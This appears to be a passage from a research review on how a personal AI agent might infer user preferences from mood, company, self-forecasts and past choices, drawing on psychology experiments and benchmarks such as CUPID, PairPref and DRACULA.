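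Meier and colleagues cite evidence from US immigration courts that judges are less lenient on hot days. Holger Spamann re-examined that evidence in *No, Judges Are Not Influenced by Outdoor Temperature (or Other Weather)* (2020) and traced the result to data errors and the selection of cases. After he made corrections and added cases, the effect was close to zero.

### Sadness and impatience

A mood could change what people choose without changing how they view their lives. The best evidence for this concerns sadness. In *The Financial Costs of Sadness* (2013), Jennifer Lerner, Ye Li and Elke Weber randomly assigned people to a sad or a neutral state, then offered them choices between money now and more money later. To avoid waiting three months, the typical sad participant accepted between 13% and 34% less immediate money than the typical neutral one. For example, if the neutral person would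 accept $50 today, the sad one would accept between $33 and $44.

Sadness made people more impatient for money when one payment was immediate, but not when both were in the future. In the model that explained the snack choices, sadness lowered β, the weight on everything that is not immediate, but did not change the ordinary discount δ. Disgust had no such effect, so knowing only that someone was in a "bad mood" would not be enough to predict even this one kind of choice.

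The effect extends to things people consume. In one experiment in *Sadness, but Not All Negative Emotions, Heightens Addictive Substance Use* (2020), Dorison and colleagues had 158 smokers watch either a sad or a neutral video. Those who watched the sad video were more impatient to smoke and took larger puffs. Lerner worked on both papers, so large replications by other laboratories would make the case stronger.

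Outside the laboratory, *Emotions, Risk Attitudes, and Patience* (Armando Meier, 2019) used a German survey that questions the same people every year. When people reported more happiness, anger or fear than in other years, their willingness to take risks and their patience changed too. Because this compares people with themselves, lasting differences between cheerful people and others can't explain the result. But the survey asks about emotions over several weeks, so it is better evidence about a bad month than a bad evening, and other events in a person's life could change both their emotions and their patience.

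For a personal agent, sadness matters most when a user wants something immediately and will have to live with the choice later. It doesn't help the agent predict whether the user would like a particular food.

### Small averages and individual people

The small averages in these studies do not mean that states have small effects on everyone. Suppose a person's choice on a particular occasion follows

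choice = a + b · state + other influences

where a is what the person usually chooses and b is how much their state changes it. Each person has their own a and b, but most studies report only the average b. An average of 0.05 standard deviations, like the one for urgency at the end of a shift, could mean that everyone shifts by 0.05. It could also mean that one person in twenty shifts by a full standard deviation and the others do not shift at all. Or people might move in opposite directions. If 21 people out of 40 shift by one standard deviation one way and 19 shift by as much the other way, the average is again 0.05.

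Measuring each person once cannot distinguish these cases, because a tired person's choice does not reveal what they would have chosen when rested. Researchers have to observe the same people many times in both states and let b differ from person to person. Andersson and colleagues had repeated observations, but their model let a, and not b, differ between nurses, so it could not have detected that one nurse became more cautious when tired while another became less so. Maier and colleagues did let the trend over the day differ between doctors.

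In *Come Rain or Come Shine* (2011), Theo Klimstra and colleagues compared the daily moods of 415 adolescents over 30 days with local weather records and identified four types: some felt better in warm, sunny weather, some felt worse in it, some felt particularly bad in the rain, and some hardly reacted. The same types appeared among the adolescents' mothers. Averaging across the types makes the weather seem to have almost no effect on mood, even though it affects many of these people. The study did not measure whether the weather also changed their choices.

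A personal agent is well placed to collect this kind of evidence because it sees the same person order dinner again and again, but it would take a while. Suppose a user is exhausted on one evening in ten, and freely chooses soup on 20% of rested evenings and 60% of exhausted ones. After 100 evenings, the difference of 40 points would be about 2.5 times its standard error, enough to be fairly confident that it is real. If exhaustion raised the share of soup only from 20% to 30%, reaching even two standard errors would take about 900 evenings, or two and a half years.

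These figures are for a case where the agent knows which evenings the user was exhausted and the user chooses freely each time. An agent that automatically orders the usual noodles doesn't learn when the user would have preferred soup.

### Whether to change the order

Even with exact information about what its user likes in each state, an agent needs good evidence about which state the user is in tonight. The user in the dinner example values soup 3 points more than noodles when exhausted and 3 points less when rested, so soup is the better order only if the chance of exhaustion is above 50%. That chance starts at 10%, so a clue would have to be more than nine times as common on exhausted evenings as on rested ones to justify ordering soup.

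The time of an order is unlikely to be that informative. Suppose the user orders after nine o'clock on 60% of exhausted evenings and 20% of rested ones. A late order then raises the chance that the user is exhausted from 10% to 25%, and switching to soup whenever the order is late would leave the user worse off by an average of 1.5 points. A guess based on mood has to meet the same standard, and the agent also has to know which way the mood changes this particular user's wishes, which research on averages cannot show.

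Decision fatigue would not justify a switch either, even if the effect were large, because the theory predicts that tired people choose whatever takes the least thought, which for this user is the usual noodles. The theory is also a reason to be careful with the order history, since a user who ordered noodles on tired evenings may have been avoiding a decision.

So neither the time of day nor a guess about mood is enough reason for an assistant to depart from a user's usual choice. It would have enough reason if the user said they were worn out and it knew what they like on such evenings, or if their past choices showed a pattern strong enough to meet the standard above. A weaker clue could still justify listing soup beside the noodles in the approval request, since the user would need only a glance to consider it.

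## Restaurant orders and requests that depend on who else is present

An agent may have to guess at a user's state, such as whether they are tired, but context such as who they are meeting for dinner often appears in a calendar, a message thread or a booking the agent made. If people's preferences change with their company, that might be the easiest kind of variation for an agent to follow. But the best-known experiments on group ordering raise doubts about whether people who order differently in company really want something different.

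### Beer ordered aloud and on paper

Ariely and Levav (2000), in *Sequential Choice in Group Settings*, began with lunch. They collected the order slips of 814 tables (2,202 diners) at a Chinese restaurant in North Carolina that served individual portions, and measured the variety at each table as

V = (number of different dishes − 1) / (number of diners − 1)

V is 0 if everyone at a table orders the same dish and 1 if all the orders differ. A computer program then reassigned the same orders to random tables 100 times. V averaged 0.952 for the real tables and 0.925 for the random ones, and none of the 100 random sets was as varied as the real one. The difference is small in practice. Of the 428 tables for two, about 15 (3.5%) ordered the same dish, compared with about 25 (5.8%) when orders were assigned randomly.

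For a second study, the researchers posed as waiters at a microbrewery and offered 100 tables free samples of four beers. At half the tables, people ordered aloud one after another, in a random sequence set by the waiter. At the other half, each person marked a choice on their own menu without consulting anyone. Everyone then rated their beer from 0 to 10 and said whether they wished they had ordered a different one.

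Variety was much higher when people ordered aloud (0.84) than when they used paper (0.46). People who ordered aloud also liked their beer less, by 0.95 points on average (95% interval about 0.35 to 1.55). Most of the dissatisfaction came from those who ordered after someone else:

| How they ordered | Average liking | Wished they had ordered another beer |
|---|---|---|
| On paper | 7.75 | 12% |
| Aloud, first at the table | 7.26 | 24% |
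| Aloud, after someone else | 6.48 | 48% |

Ariely and Levav conclude that later customers avoided beers their companions had already chosen, and so gave up the one they would have enjoyed most. Envy may also have caused regret, because tables that ordered aloud had more kinds of beer on them. That might be why even the first customers, who had nobody to avoid copying, had regrets twice as often as people who ordered on paper, although with 50 first customers this could be chance. The variety of beers does not explain why later customers had more regrets than the first customer at the same table.

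A third study, with 45 groups of business students choosing wine, found the same effect of position. Those who chose first rated their wine 6.7 on average, and the others 5.6. But everyone ordered aloud, so the comparison with private orders comes only from the 100 tables at the brewery.

### Copying companions and avoiding them

Lee, Kim and Kwak (2018) analyzed receipts from a café in *A multi-attribute examination of consumer conformity in group-level ordering* and found that customers tended to choose what others in their group had already ordered. Friends may also order alike because they have similar tastes or because it is a hot day, so receipts are weaker evidence of influence than an experiment. Scientific American's *Healthy Friends Linked to Healthy Food Choices* describes a restaurant study with a similar result. Ellison, one of the study's researchers, suggests that a person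 who orders a healthy dish first may influence the rest of the table.

People can both copy and avoid their companions' choices in a single order. Ariely and Levav point out that diners who choose different dishes still tend to match each other in price and type of dish, and that one person rarely orders only a small salad while everyone else has a main course. How much the group agrees may also matter. In two studies reported in *Revisiting Individual Choices in Group Settings*, Quester and Steyer (2010) found that the effect of the group's opinion depended on how unanimous the group was, and that the earlier pattern held only at some levels of agreement.

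Culture might also affect whether people match their companions' orders or avoid them. Ariely repeated the beer experiment in Hong Kong and found that people tended to order the same beer as their companions, according to a review by the economist Herbert Gintis that Econlib (2008) quotes. However, researchers disagree about how far this generalises. *To seek variety or uniformity* (Yoon, Suk and colleagues, 2011) describes two opposing predictions for collectivist cultures, which put more weight on the group. One is that people follow their companions' choices, and the other is that those choices have little influence on them. Given this disagreement, an agent should not use a user's nationality to guess whether they want to match their friends.

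### Whether company changes the wish or only the order

The brewery results can be interpreted in two ways. Being with others may change what people want, for example because they enjoy having several beers to compare or because they value being different. Or people's tastes may stay the same while being with others changes what they are willing to be seen choosing.

Suppose a user values amber ale at 8 and lager at 7, and a friend has just ordered the amber ale. Ordering something different from the friend is worth 2 extra points to the user, so the user says "lager" (9 against 8). Now suppose an agent silently places the order from the user's phone.

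- **If the user wants variety at the table**, the 2 points remain, and the agent should order lager. To do so it must know what the friend ordered. It must also know that this user likes to differ, since another user might prefer to match.
- **If the user only wants to avoid looking like a copycat**, a silent order removes most of the awkwardness and the agent should order the amber ale. The same policy would work for someone who feels pressure to conform, because that pressure also weakens when nobody hears the order.

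An agent that learned from past orders without considering who was present might mistakenly bring the user lager when they are drinking alone, if most of those orders came from evenings with friends.

The lower ratings and greater regret suggest that many people at the brewery gave up something they wanted. But the survey measured whether they liked the beer, not whether they enjoyed the evening, and someone might willingly accept a slightly worse beer to seem more interesting. Gintis similarly objects that valuing conformity or diversity is not irrational. The wine study offers some support for this view, because groups whose members scored higher on a questionnaire about the need to be unique chose more varied wines.

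Ariely and Levav suggest that timing contributes. People get the social benefit of an order as soon as they speak but taste the food later, so they may give the social benefit too much weight. People show the same kind of reversal when they choose fruit for next week but a Snickers for now. If Ariely and Levav are right, an order that an agent took that morning would better reflect the user's taste, though none of these studies tested this.

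Companions can also change what people want by giving them information. In an experiment at a restaurant in China, Hanming Fang and colleagues put placards on tables. Demand for the previous week's five most popular dishes rose by 13% to 20% when the placards identified them as the most popular, but listing dishes merely as samples had no significant effect, the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported. Fang thought the diners were learning which dishes were good, and that conformity was probably a weak influence because they were following strangers who had left a week earlier, according to Duke Today (2009). An agent should keep using such information even when it orders privately.

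The brewery experiment cannot show which interpretation is right, because with paper menus people could not hear their friends' orders and their friends could not hear theirs. A better test would let people hear the other orders, then choose in secret and drink from identical opaque cups. If they still avoided their friends' beers, they would be doing it for themselves.

### Requests that depend on a collaborator

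Company also affects the help that people want with their work. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) describes a researcher who is writing papers with two colleagues. The researcher wants to emphasise classical methods in the paper with Dr Chen, because of past disagreements, and computational methods in the paper with Dr Park, who argued for them. An assistant that learned only one of these preferences would be wrong for one of the papers.

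CUPID is a benchmark of 756 such problems, with histories written by a language model. The model invented 252 people and gave each one eight "context factors", such as a colleague, a tool or an event, with a preference attached to each factor. It then wrote a series of occasions on which each person asks an AI assistant for help. In every opening request, the user names the relevant factor but does not state the preference.

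A second model played the user, and a weaker third model played the assistant. The simulated user scored each reply from 1 to 10 and hinted at what was wrong with it until the assistant earned a 10. Human annotators checked that the conversations revealed the preferences, and the researchers edited about 9% of the problems by hand.

Each problem contains eight past conversations and a new request. The problems come in three equal groups:

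- **Consistent.** Some past conversations involve the same factor and the same preference as the new request.
- **Contrastive.** The history also includes a similar factor with the opposite preference, as with the two colleagues.
- **Changing.** The user once held the opposite preference about the same factor, then changed their mind.

The model must infer the unstated preference. Another model then splits the true and inferred preferences into separate requirements and compares them, giving half credit for partial matches. Precision is the share of inferred requirements that the true preference covers, and recall is the share of true requirements that the model found. If the true preference has three requirements and the model lists four, two of which are correct, precision is 50% and recall is 67%.

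The best of the ten models that Kim and colleagues tested did about that well. They also ran a version with only the relevant past conversations:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Precision, relevant conversations only | Recall, relevant conversations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 65% | 70% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 60% | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 52% | 57% | 78% |
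| Mistral 7B | 27% | 31% | 47% | 60% |

Much of the difficulty was therefore finding the right conversations among eight. Kim and colleagues examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86% used preferences from the wrong context. Models did best on the changing problems, apparently because they favoured recent conversations, which tended to be the relevant ones there. The same habit would lead a model to use the wrong preferences for a researcher who worked with Dr Park yesterday and is writing to Dr Chen today.

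DeepSeek-R1 did much better when the researchers supplied the preference than when it had to infer it, with its replies scoring 9.7 out of 10 compared with 7.7.

### Newer models and a shared bowl of noodles

These models are now old, and the closest results for newer ones come from a different benchmark. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The models were given the user's preference and only had to decide whether it applied. In one problem, a user who thinks mild food isn't worth ordering asks what to get at a noodle place. The user is eating alone in one version and sharing a bowl in the other with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

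When the models chose from four prepared replies, Claude Opus 5 did best, handling both versions correctly in 66% of pairs. When they wrote their own replies, the best result was 18%, from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The usual mistake was following the preference in both versions, which happened in 71% to 92% of pairs. A stricter instruction, which told models that a preference can be true without applying, raised GPT-6 Astra's success from 18% to 27%.

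The low scores for written replies may exaggerate the problem. A reply failed if an AI judge found that it relied, even implicitly, on a preference that did not apply, and no human checked those judgements. Lu and colleagues also excluded replies that covered both possibilities without choosing, such as one dish for eating alone and another for company, although a user might find these helpful. Still, the gap between the two tests suggests that a model can identify the right answer and then write a different one.

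Messages to other people cause similar problems. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that models that followed a user's stored preferences more closely also applied them more often where they did not belong. Neither reasoning ability nor prompting fully solved this. Dedicated memory software does not yet solve it either. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reports that even a file-based memory, which helped models choose the right preference, did not stop them from applying preferences in the wrong contexts.

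### Whether company is easier to follow than mood

Who is with the user is easier to detect than the user's mood. In the earlier example, a late order raised the chance that the user was exhausted to only 25%, while a calendar entry reading "dinner with Sam" makes it very likely that the user will be with Sam. But the models in CUPID failed even though users named the relevant person or thing in every request, which is better information than most calendars provide, so reading a calendar correctly would not have helped them.

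A calendar also leaves out much of what matters, such as whether Sam has just ordered the amber ale and whether the user minds ordering the same. A user has many more companions than moods. If they are exhausted one evening in ten, an agent has plenty of chances to learn what they like when exhausted, but it may have no record of how they write to a new colleague. CUPID avoids this problem by always including the answer in the history.

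Its constructed conversations also make the task easier, because each occasion depends on only one factor and the simulated user keeps giving feedback until the assistant has met every requirement. A real user might accept a mediocre draft and fix it themselves. Kim and colleagues expect assistants to perform worse in realistic settings.

In one respect, though, CUPID may be harder than ordinary life. It deliberately uses preferences that a model could not guess from common sense, such as wanting instructions for one particular telescope to include detailed warnings. Many real differences are more predictable. For example, an assistant needs no history to know that most people write more formally to a tax office than to a friend. The scores therefore do not show how often an assistant would get everyday requests wrong.

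CUPID also cannot show whether users regret their requests, because its users are invented and the preference in the script is correct by definition. It cannot reveal, for example, a researcher who says they want classical methods and later wishes they had stood up to Dr Chen. The main finding at the brewery was that people's orders did not always match their later ratings. *MemoryCD* (2026) uses the histories of real users, partly because earlier memory benchmarks did not capture whether people were satisfied in practice.

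No one has compared company and mood directly. PairPref includes 205 pairs in which the companions change and 72 in which the user's emotional state changes, but Lu and colleagues do not report separate scores for the two groups.

An agent can more easily tell from past records who was with the user than what mood the user was in. It can search old messages for Dr Chen's name and give the model only those conversations, but nothing in an order history marks the evenings when the user was exhausted. The table above shows gains of about 20 points of precision for most models, which suggests how much such a search could help. These gains are probably an upper limit, because Kim and colleagues also removed conversations that reflected an outdated preference, and a search by name would still find those.

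## How accurately people predict their own feelings and tastes

When its records don't cover a situation, an agent can ask the user in advance. Before a day of job interviews, it might ask how they expect to feel that evening, and before a monthly grocery order, which snacks they will want. The answer to the first question is an affective forecast, a person's prediction of their own future feelings. An agent needs forecasts about ordinary days, but psychologists have mostly studied forecasts about rare events like break-ups and elections, and many concluded that people are bad at making them.

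### Forecasts of tomorrow

Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, followed 209 adults for a week. Nine times a day, an app prompted participants to rate four positive and four negative feelings, such as "relaxed" and "anxious", from 0 to 100. Each evening they forecast the same feelings for the next day. They made this forecast before rating the day just ended, so that the rating would not influence it.

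Forecasts of feelings can be scored in two ways. Absolute accuracy is how close a forecast is to the feeling later reported. Relative accuracy is how well forecasts track whether feelings will be higher or lower than usual. Suppose someone who usually rates their positive feelings at 50 forecasts 80 for the next day, then reports 60. Their forecast is 20 points off, but it correctly predicts a better day than usual. If they forecast 48 and report 52, the forecast is only 4 points off, but it wrongly predicts a worse day than usual.

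People's relative accuracy was better than chance but not very good. When someone forecast 10 points more positive feeling than usual, their ratings the next day were about 2.6 points higher than usual, and for negative feeling the figure was 2.5 points. These slopes of about 0.25 mean that people tended to get the direction right but greatly exaggerated how unusual the next day would be. If a user predicts that tomorrow will be 20 points better than usual, an agent should expect it to be about 5 points better.

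A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the forecasts also account for only about 5% of the variation in one person's feelings from moment to moment, partly because a single forecast for the whole day cannot capture a bad hour after lunch. They account for 6% to 10% of the variation in people's ratings of the whole day, made that evening. The results were similar after the researchers controlled for how people had felt on the day they made the forecast. This means the forecasts contained some information about the next day, and people were not just assuming that their current mood would continue, as projection bias would lead them to.

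In the momentary ratings, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all variation that comes from lasting differences between people, was 0.52 for positive feeling and 0.59 for negative feeling. The remaining 48% and 41% came from differences in the same person's ratings over time. An agent that knew exactly how cheerful each user was on average would therefore miss nearly half of the variation in cheerfulness. Some of this variation is noise, because people don't use a rating slider perfectly consistently, and a change in feeling does not always change what a person wants.

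### Forecasts of a named event

In a second study, Moeck and colleagues analysed two weeks of diaries from 69 Stanford students and alumni. Each morning, participants named the thing they were least looking forward to that day and predicted how it would make them feel, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the evening, they rated how it had made them feel.

The slopes were much steeper, at 0.61 for positive feeling and 0.48 for negative feeling. By the same rough calculation, these forecasts account for nearly a quarter of the variation within a person. That is surprisingly good given that in 176 of the 703 evening surveys, participants said the event had not gone at all as expected. (The researchers left out 28 of these because the event had clearly not happened.)

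The two studies cannot show how much naming a particular event helped, because they also differed in other ways. The first group had to forecast overnight, whereas the participants asked about an event made their forecasts on the same day, after they knew how they had slept. Their evening survey also showed them their own description of the event, which may have reminded them of what they had predicted. The studies therefore don't establish that an agent should always ask about a particular event and not about the day as a whole.

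Participants expected the events to be slightly worse than they were. They overestimated negative feeling by 0.16 points and underestimated positive feeling by 0.15. Errors like these could arise even if people were not generally pessimistic. If forecasts contain a little random error, the event someone picks as the worst of the day will often be one they have judged too harshly.

Research on people's scheduled activities found similarly small errors. In *“Worse than I anticipated” or “This isn’t so bad”?* (2020), 62% of forecasts of positive feeling and 71% of forecasts of negative feeling were within half a scale point of what people later reported. Forecasts of single emotions were less accurate, and only 45% of happiness forecasts were that close.

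### A week that looks worse than it feels

Before the week began, the 209 adults in the first study also forecast how they would feel over the whole week. The table shows how far these forecasts and the daily ones were from what people reported, in points out of 100. A plus sign means people forecast more of the feeling than they reported.

| Forecast | Compared with | Positive feeling | Negative feeling |
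|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | Ratings during the day | +3.3 | +5.7 |
| Tomorrow | Recall that evening | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| Next week | Ratings during the week | +3.3 | +16.0 |
| Next week | Recall at the end of the week | −2.2 | +8.1 |

Most of these errors are small, and the two negative numbers are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The exception is negative feeling over the coming week. People forecast an average of about 40, but their ratings during the week averaged 24.

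At the end of the week, participants remembered a level of about 32, roughly halfway between their forecasts and their momentary ratings. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts match recollections better than they match momentary ratings because forecasts and recollections both draw on memory, while momentary ratings draw on current experience. An agent will therefore find it hard to detect a forecasting error by asking the user afterward. Suppose a user says on Sunday that next week will be dreadful and asks the agent to cancel their evening plans. If the agent asks the following Sunday how the week went, the user's memory will partly confirm the forecast, even if most of the evenings were fine.

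Daily forecasts of negative feeling averaged about 30, ten points lower than the weekly ones, so asking one evening at a time may avoid much of the exaggeration. But people made the weekly forecast only once, before they had rated any of the week's moments, so lack of practice might explain some of the difference.

People who forecast a worse week than other people do also tend to have a worse week. But each person made only one weekly forecast, so the study cannot show whether people can predict which of their own weeks will be good or bad, which an agent would need to know.

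### The impact bias and the argument over wording

These mostly small errors contrast with the impact bias, a well-known earlier finding that people tend to overestimate how strongly or for how long an event will affect their feelings. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) reported six studies in which people overestimated how long they would feel bad after events such as a break-up, a failure to get tenure and a rejection by an employer. They argued that people don't realise how effectively they will rationalise a disappointment. Someone whose partner leaves, for example, may soon decide that the two of them were never suited. People also tend to think only about the event and forget what else will occupy them by then, an error called focalism.

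*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) argued that the way researchers ask about feelings exaggerates the bias. In a typical study, participants imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later they report how happy they are in general, and nobody mentions the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that participants, having just imagined the event, took the first question to mean "how will you feel about the event?"

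Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, researchers asked 394 students who favoured either Barack Obama or John McCain to predict how happy they would be if Obama won. After he won, the researchers asked some students how happy they were in general and others how happy they were about the result. McCain supporters asked the general question were much happier than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations, while those asked about the result were about as unhappy as they had expected. Across both camps, the correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 for students asked about the result and 0.30 for those asked about their happiness in general.

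The correlation of 0.89 overstates how well the students predicted their feelings, because Obama's supporters predicted a happiness of about 7.5 out of 9 and McCain's predicted about 3. If the later ratings were similarly spread out, this difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.55, even if the students knew nothing about their future feelings except which candidate they supported. Among supporters of the same candidate, the correlation would still be about 0.75, which is impressive. But the students already had opinions about Obama, and may have needed little more than those to predict how they would feel about his victory.

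In another experiment, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had interpreted the forecasting question. Between 75% and 81% of those who answered the general version said they had taken it to be about their feelings towards the election result. Clarifying the question also made predictions more moderate. Students predicted a general happiness of 5.1 out of 9 after a disappointing exam grade if they had first answered two short questions about their reaction to the grade, and 4.3 if they had not.

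The researchers then combined 84 earlier studies. People overestimated how strongly they would feel by an average of 0.80 standard deviations when they reported their general feelings after a delay, but were accurate on average when they reported their feelings about the event immediately.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that this analysis omitted many contradictory studies, misclassified others and combined conditions that were meant to produce opposite effects. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, accused Wilson and Gilbert of recoding studies selectively. Wilson and Gilbert's coding raises the average error for immediate questions about the event from zero to between 0.35 and 0.50 standard deviations.

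A new experiment in the 2013 reply helps explain the disagreement. One group read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it, averaging 4.9 on a nine-point scale. People who read the article averaged 4.3 if they rated their feelings immediately, 3.4 if they first answered questions about how well written it was, and 2.9 if they first watched a neutral two-minute video. The predictions were slightly too high for the immediate reaction, a difference that could be due to chance, but much too high for how people felt two minutes later.

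Later studies of exam grades and the 2016 US election, with 643 and 706 participants, support this distinction. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) found that people predicted how intensely they would feel about an event better than how often they would feel that way or how much the event would affect their mood. Their overestimate of the effect on mood grew as time passed.

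The wording of the question probably accounts for part of the impact bias, but people do overestimate how much a single event will affect their later mood. This kind of misreading probably doesn't explain the 16-point error about the coming week, because that question didn't mention any event.

### Comparing people and comparing days

Psychologists Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling defended people's emotional forecasts on different grounds. Their reanalysis of 16 studies with 1,074 participants found that the forecasts were more accurate in relative than in absolute terms, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* Levine and colleagues note that the average correlation between forecast and feeling was 0.28.

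That correlation compares people with each other. Those who expected to feel worst tended to be the ones who did. Gosling gives the example of an HIV clinic that wants to know which clients will most need a counsellor if they test positive. An agent with one user instead needs to know which of that user's days will be worse than others.

Comparisons between people and within people can give very different results. In the week-long study by Moeck and colleagues, the slopes for tomorrow's feelings were about 0.8 between people but only 0.25 within them. Much of the difference probably arises because cheerful people expect better days than gloomy people do. After a few weeks, an agent would already be able to estimate how cheerful its user usually is.

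### Predicting changes in taste

A user may predict their mood correctly and still be wrong about what they will like. *Predicting a changing taste* (Kahneman and Snell, 1992) tested whether people can foresee how their liking for something will change. In one experiment, as Read and Loewenstein describe it, participants ate a bowl of yogurt while listening to the same piece of music on seven consecutive days. On the first day, they predicted that they would like both much less by the seventh. Instead, they came to like the yogurt more, and their liking for the music fell less than they had expected.

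People who expect to tire of things sooner than they will are likely to choose too much variety when they order ahead. In an experiment by the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson, people chose snacks for three days. When they chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% when they chose one each day.

In *Diversification Bias*, Read and Loewenstein (1995) repeated this with 378 students, who chose from six snacks for three weekly classes in seven versions of the task. In the standard versions, 45% of those who chose in advance picked three different snacks, compared with 8% of those who chose each week. Letting students taste every snack before choosing made no difference, so uncertainty about what they liked was probably not why they chose variety.

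To check whether the advance choices were mistakes, the researchers asked students in the second and third weeks if they would prefer a different snack from the one they had ordered. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 37 changed their minds at least once, and 31 of these wanted less variety than they had planned. Random changes of mind would more often have increased variety, because there were six snacks to choose from. But more than half of the 84 were content with what they had ordered.

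Read and Loewenstein think people imagine eating the snacks closer together in time than they actually will. A second Snickers is less appealing ten minutes after the first, but not a week later. They tested this by asking another group to choose snacks for three consecutive days and then for three consecutive weeks. The share who wanted three different snacks fell from 45% for the days to 26% for the weeks. Among people who answered the weekly question first, and so had no shorter interval to compare it with, 43% wanted three different snacks for the weeks. These choices were hypothetical, and a version with real snacks gave a weaker result in the same direction.

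People seem to be partly aware of the error. Some students chose their first snack and then predicted what they would choose in the next two weeks. They predicted less variety than a second group ordered in advance, but more than a third group chose week by week without making predictions. Asking people what they think they'll pick next week may therefore get a better answer than asking what to order for them. But the students who made predictions later chose about as much variety as they had predicted, so they may have treated their predictions as a plan.

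*Which Is Better* (2001) measured how much people enjoyed audio tracks played one after another, something their choices alone could not show. People liked the less varied sets most, but were more likely to choose varied sets when they picked all the tracks at once.

An agent that takes a month's grocery order at once makes this error more likely. If a user orders four different soups for four Fridays, the agent could point out that the user will eat them a week apart, or buy two tins of the favourite and let the user choose the other two later.

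### Asking someone who has just been there

When people predict how much they will enjoy something new, another person's experience can be a better guide than their own imagination. Gilbert et al. (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested this with women about to go on a five-minute speed date. Some predicted how much they would enjoy it from the man's profile and photograph. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. After predicting, each woman also received the other information, so they all had both kinds before the date.

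Women who relied on the stranger's report made errors about half as large as those who relied on the profile and photograph, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. But 84% of the women thought the profile and photograph would be the better guide to a future date. The sample was small, with 25 participants according to the paper's abstract and 33 women according to National Geographic, whose figure may include the eight men. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would react to an unflattering personality assessment. Knowing how one other student had reacted reduced their errors by 63% compared with reading descriptions of the possible results.

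Using other people's reports to predict how much a user will enjoy something works only when people react similarly. Suppose enjoyment of an activity has a standard deviation of σ across people. If a stranger's enjoyment is unrelated to the user's, using it to predict the user's gives an average squared error of 2σ². The stranger's report is more accurate than the user's own forecast only if the forecast's average squared error is above 2σ². If users are typically out by 20 points, σ must be below about 14. Averaging many people's reports reduces the error towards σ² and raises the limit on σ to 20. An agent can easily gather hundreds of reports on a museum or a hotel, but even the average of a thousand reviews could be a poor guide to very spicy noodles, which some people love and others can't eat.

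The reports also have to be recent. "People are very poor at remembering how happy they were," Gilbert says in *Pleasure by Proxy* (Lambert, 2010). He thinks the only question about happiness that people answer correctly is how happy they are right now. If so, an agent would learn more by asking for a quick rating just after dinner than by asking a month later which restaurants the user had enjoyed. Over time the agent would collect a set of the user's own reports, which avoid the problem of differences between people.

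### Which questions people can answer

The evidence supports asking people whether a particular event in the next day or so will leave them feeling better or worse than usual. People can also predict fairly accurately how they will feel when they think about an outcome, such as how annoyed they would be about missing a friend's party. They are much less reliable at predicting how bad a whole week will be, how long a disappointment will affect their mood and how quickly they will tire of a favourite food.

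If a user has interviews on Thursday, an agent planning dinners would therefore do better to ask whether Thursday will be more draining than most days than to ask how many evenings next week the user will be too tired to cook. The answer will still be uncertain, which makes the question less worth interrupting the user for. If dinner doesn't need to be booked ahead, the agent can wait until Thursday evening and ask how the user feels then.

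To set a rule such as "soup when I'm exhausted", a user has to know what they will want when exhausted, though they don't have to predict when that will be. None of the studies of mood tested whether people know what they will want in such a state. The closest evidence is the Amsterdam snack experiment, in which people allowed for their future hunger, but not enough.

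## Researchers asked twice what they want from an AI research assistant

An agent can learn what its user wants from rules the user writes or from the user's past choices. *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with 19 computer scientists, who used an AI agent that searches scientific papers and writes reports. Five months later, the same people answered some of the same questions again, which gives a rough idea of how predictable their answers were.

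Over five weeks, each participant picked 50 questions that other people had asked a research tool. For each question, a language model proposed eight actions the agent could take, such as adding a section on datasets or explaining ideas with analogies. Four were based on the question alone, and the other four also used papers the participant had chosen to represent their interests. The participant ticked the actions they wanted and gave reasons. The agent then wrote a report that followed the ticked actions.

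Participants made 8,103 choices. They ticked about 80% of the actions that offered a summary of key points, but only 49% of those that offered connections to other fields. They rarely refused an action because they doubted the agent could do it. More often, the action narrowed the question too much or did not suit their purpose for the report.

### Past choices and written rules as predictors

Balepur and colleagues then tested whether language models could predict the ticks. Participants had ticked 68% of the actions in the test set, so a model that always answered "yes" would be right 68% of the time without knowing anything about them. To avoid rewarding this, the study uses a score called macro-F1. F1 combines the precision and recall of the "yes" answers, measured as in CUPID but with ticks in place of requirements:

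F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of this score for "yes" and for "no". The model that always answers "yes" gets 0.81 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so its macro-F1 is about 0.40. A perfect model gets 1, and tossing a coin gets about 0.50.

GPT-5's score depended on what it knew about the participant:

| Information given to GPT-5 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The participant's own past choices | 0.683 |
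| Five rules that GPT-5 inferred from those choices | 0.631 |
| Past choices from all participants | 0.614 |
| Five rules that the participant wrote | 0.603 |
| Only how often the participant ticks actions | 0.592 |

Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the small differences among the lower four rows could be due to chance. (An appendix gives the participants' own rules a slightly higher score, 0.607.) Inferred rules also scored higher than written ones with Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, though those tests used the same set of choices.

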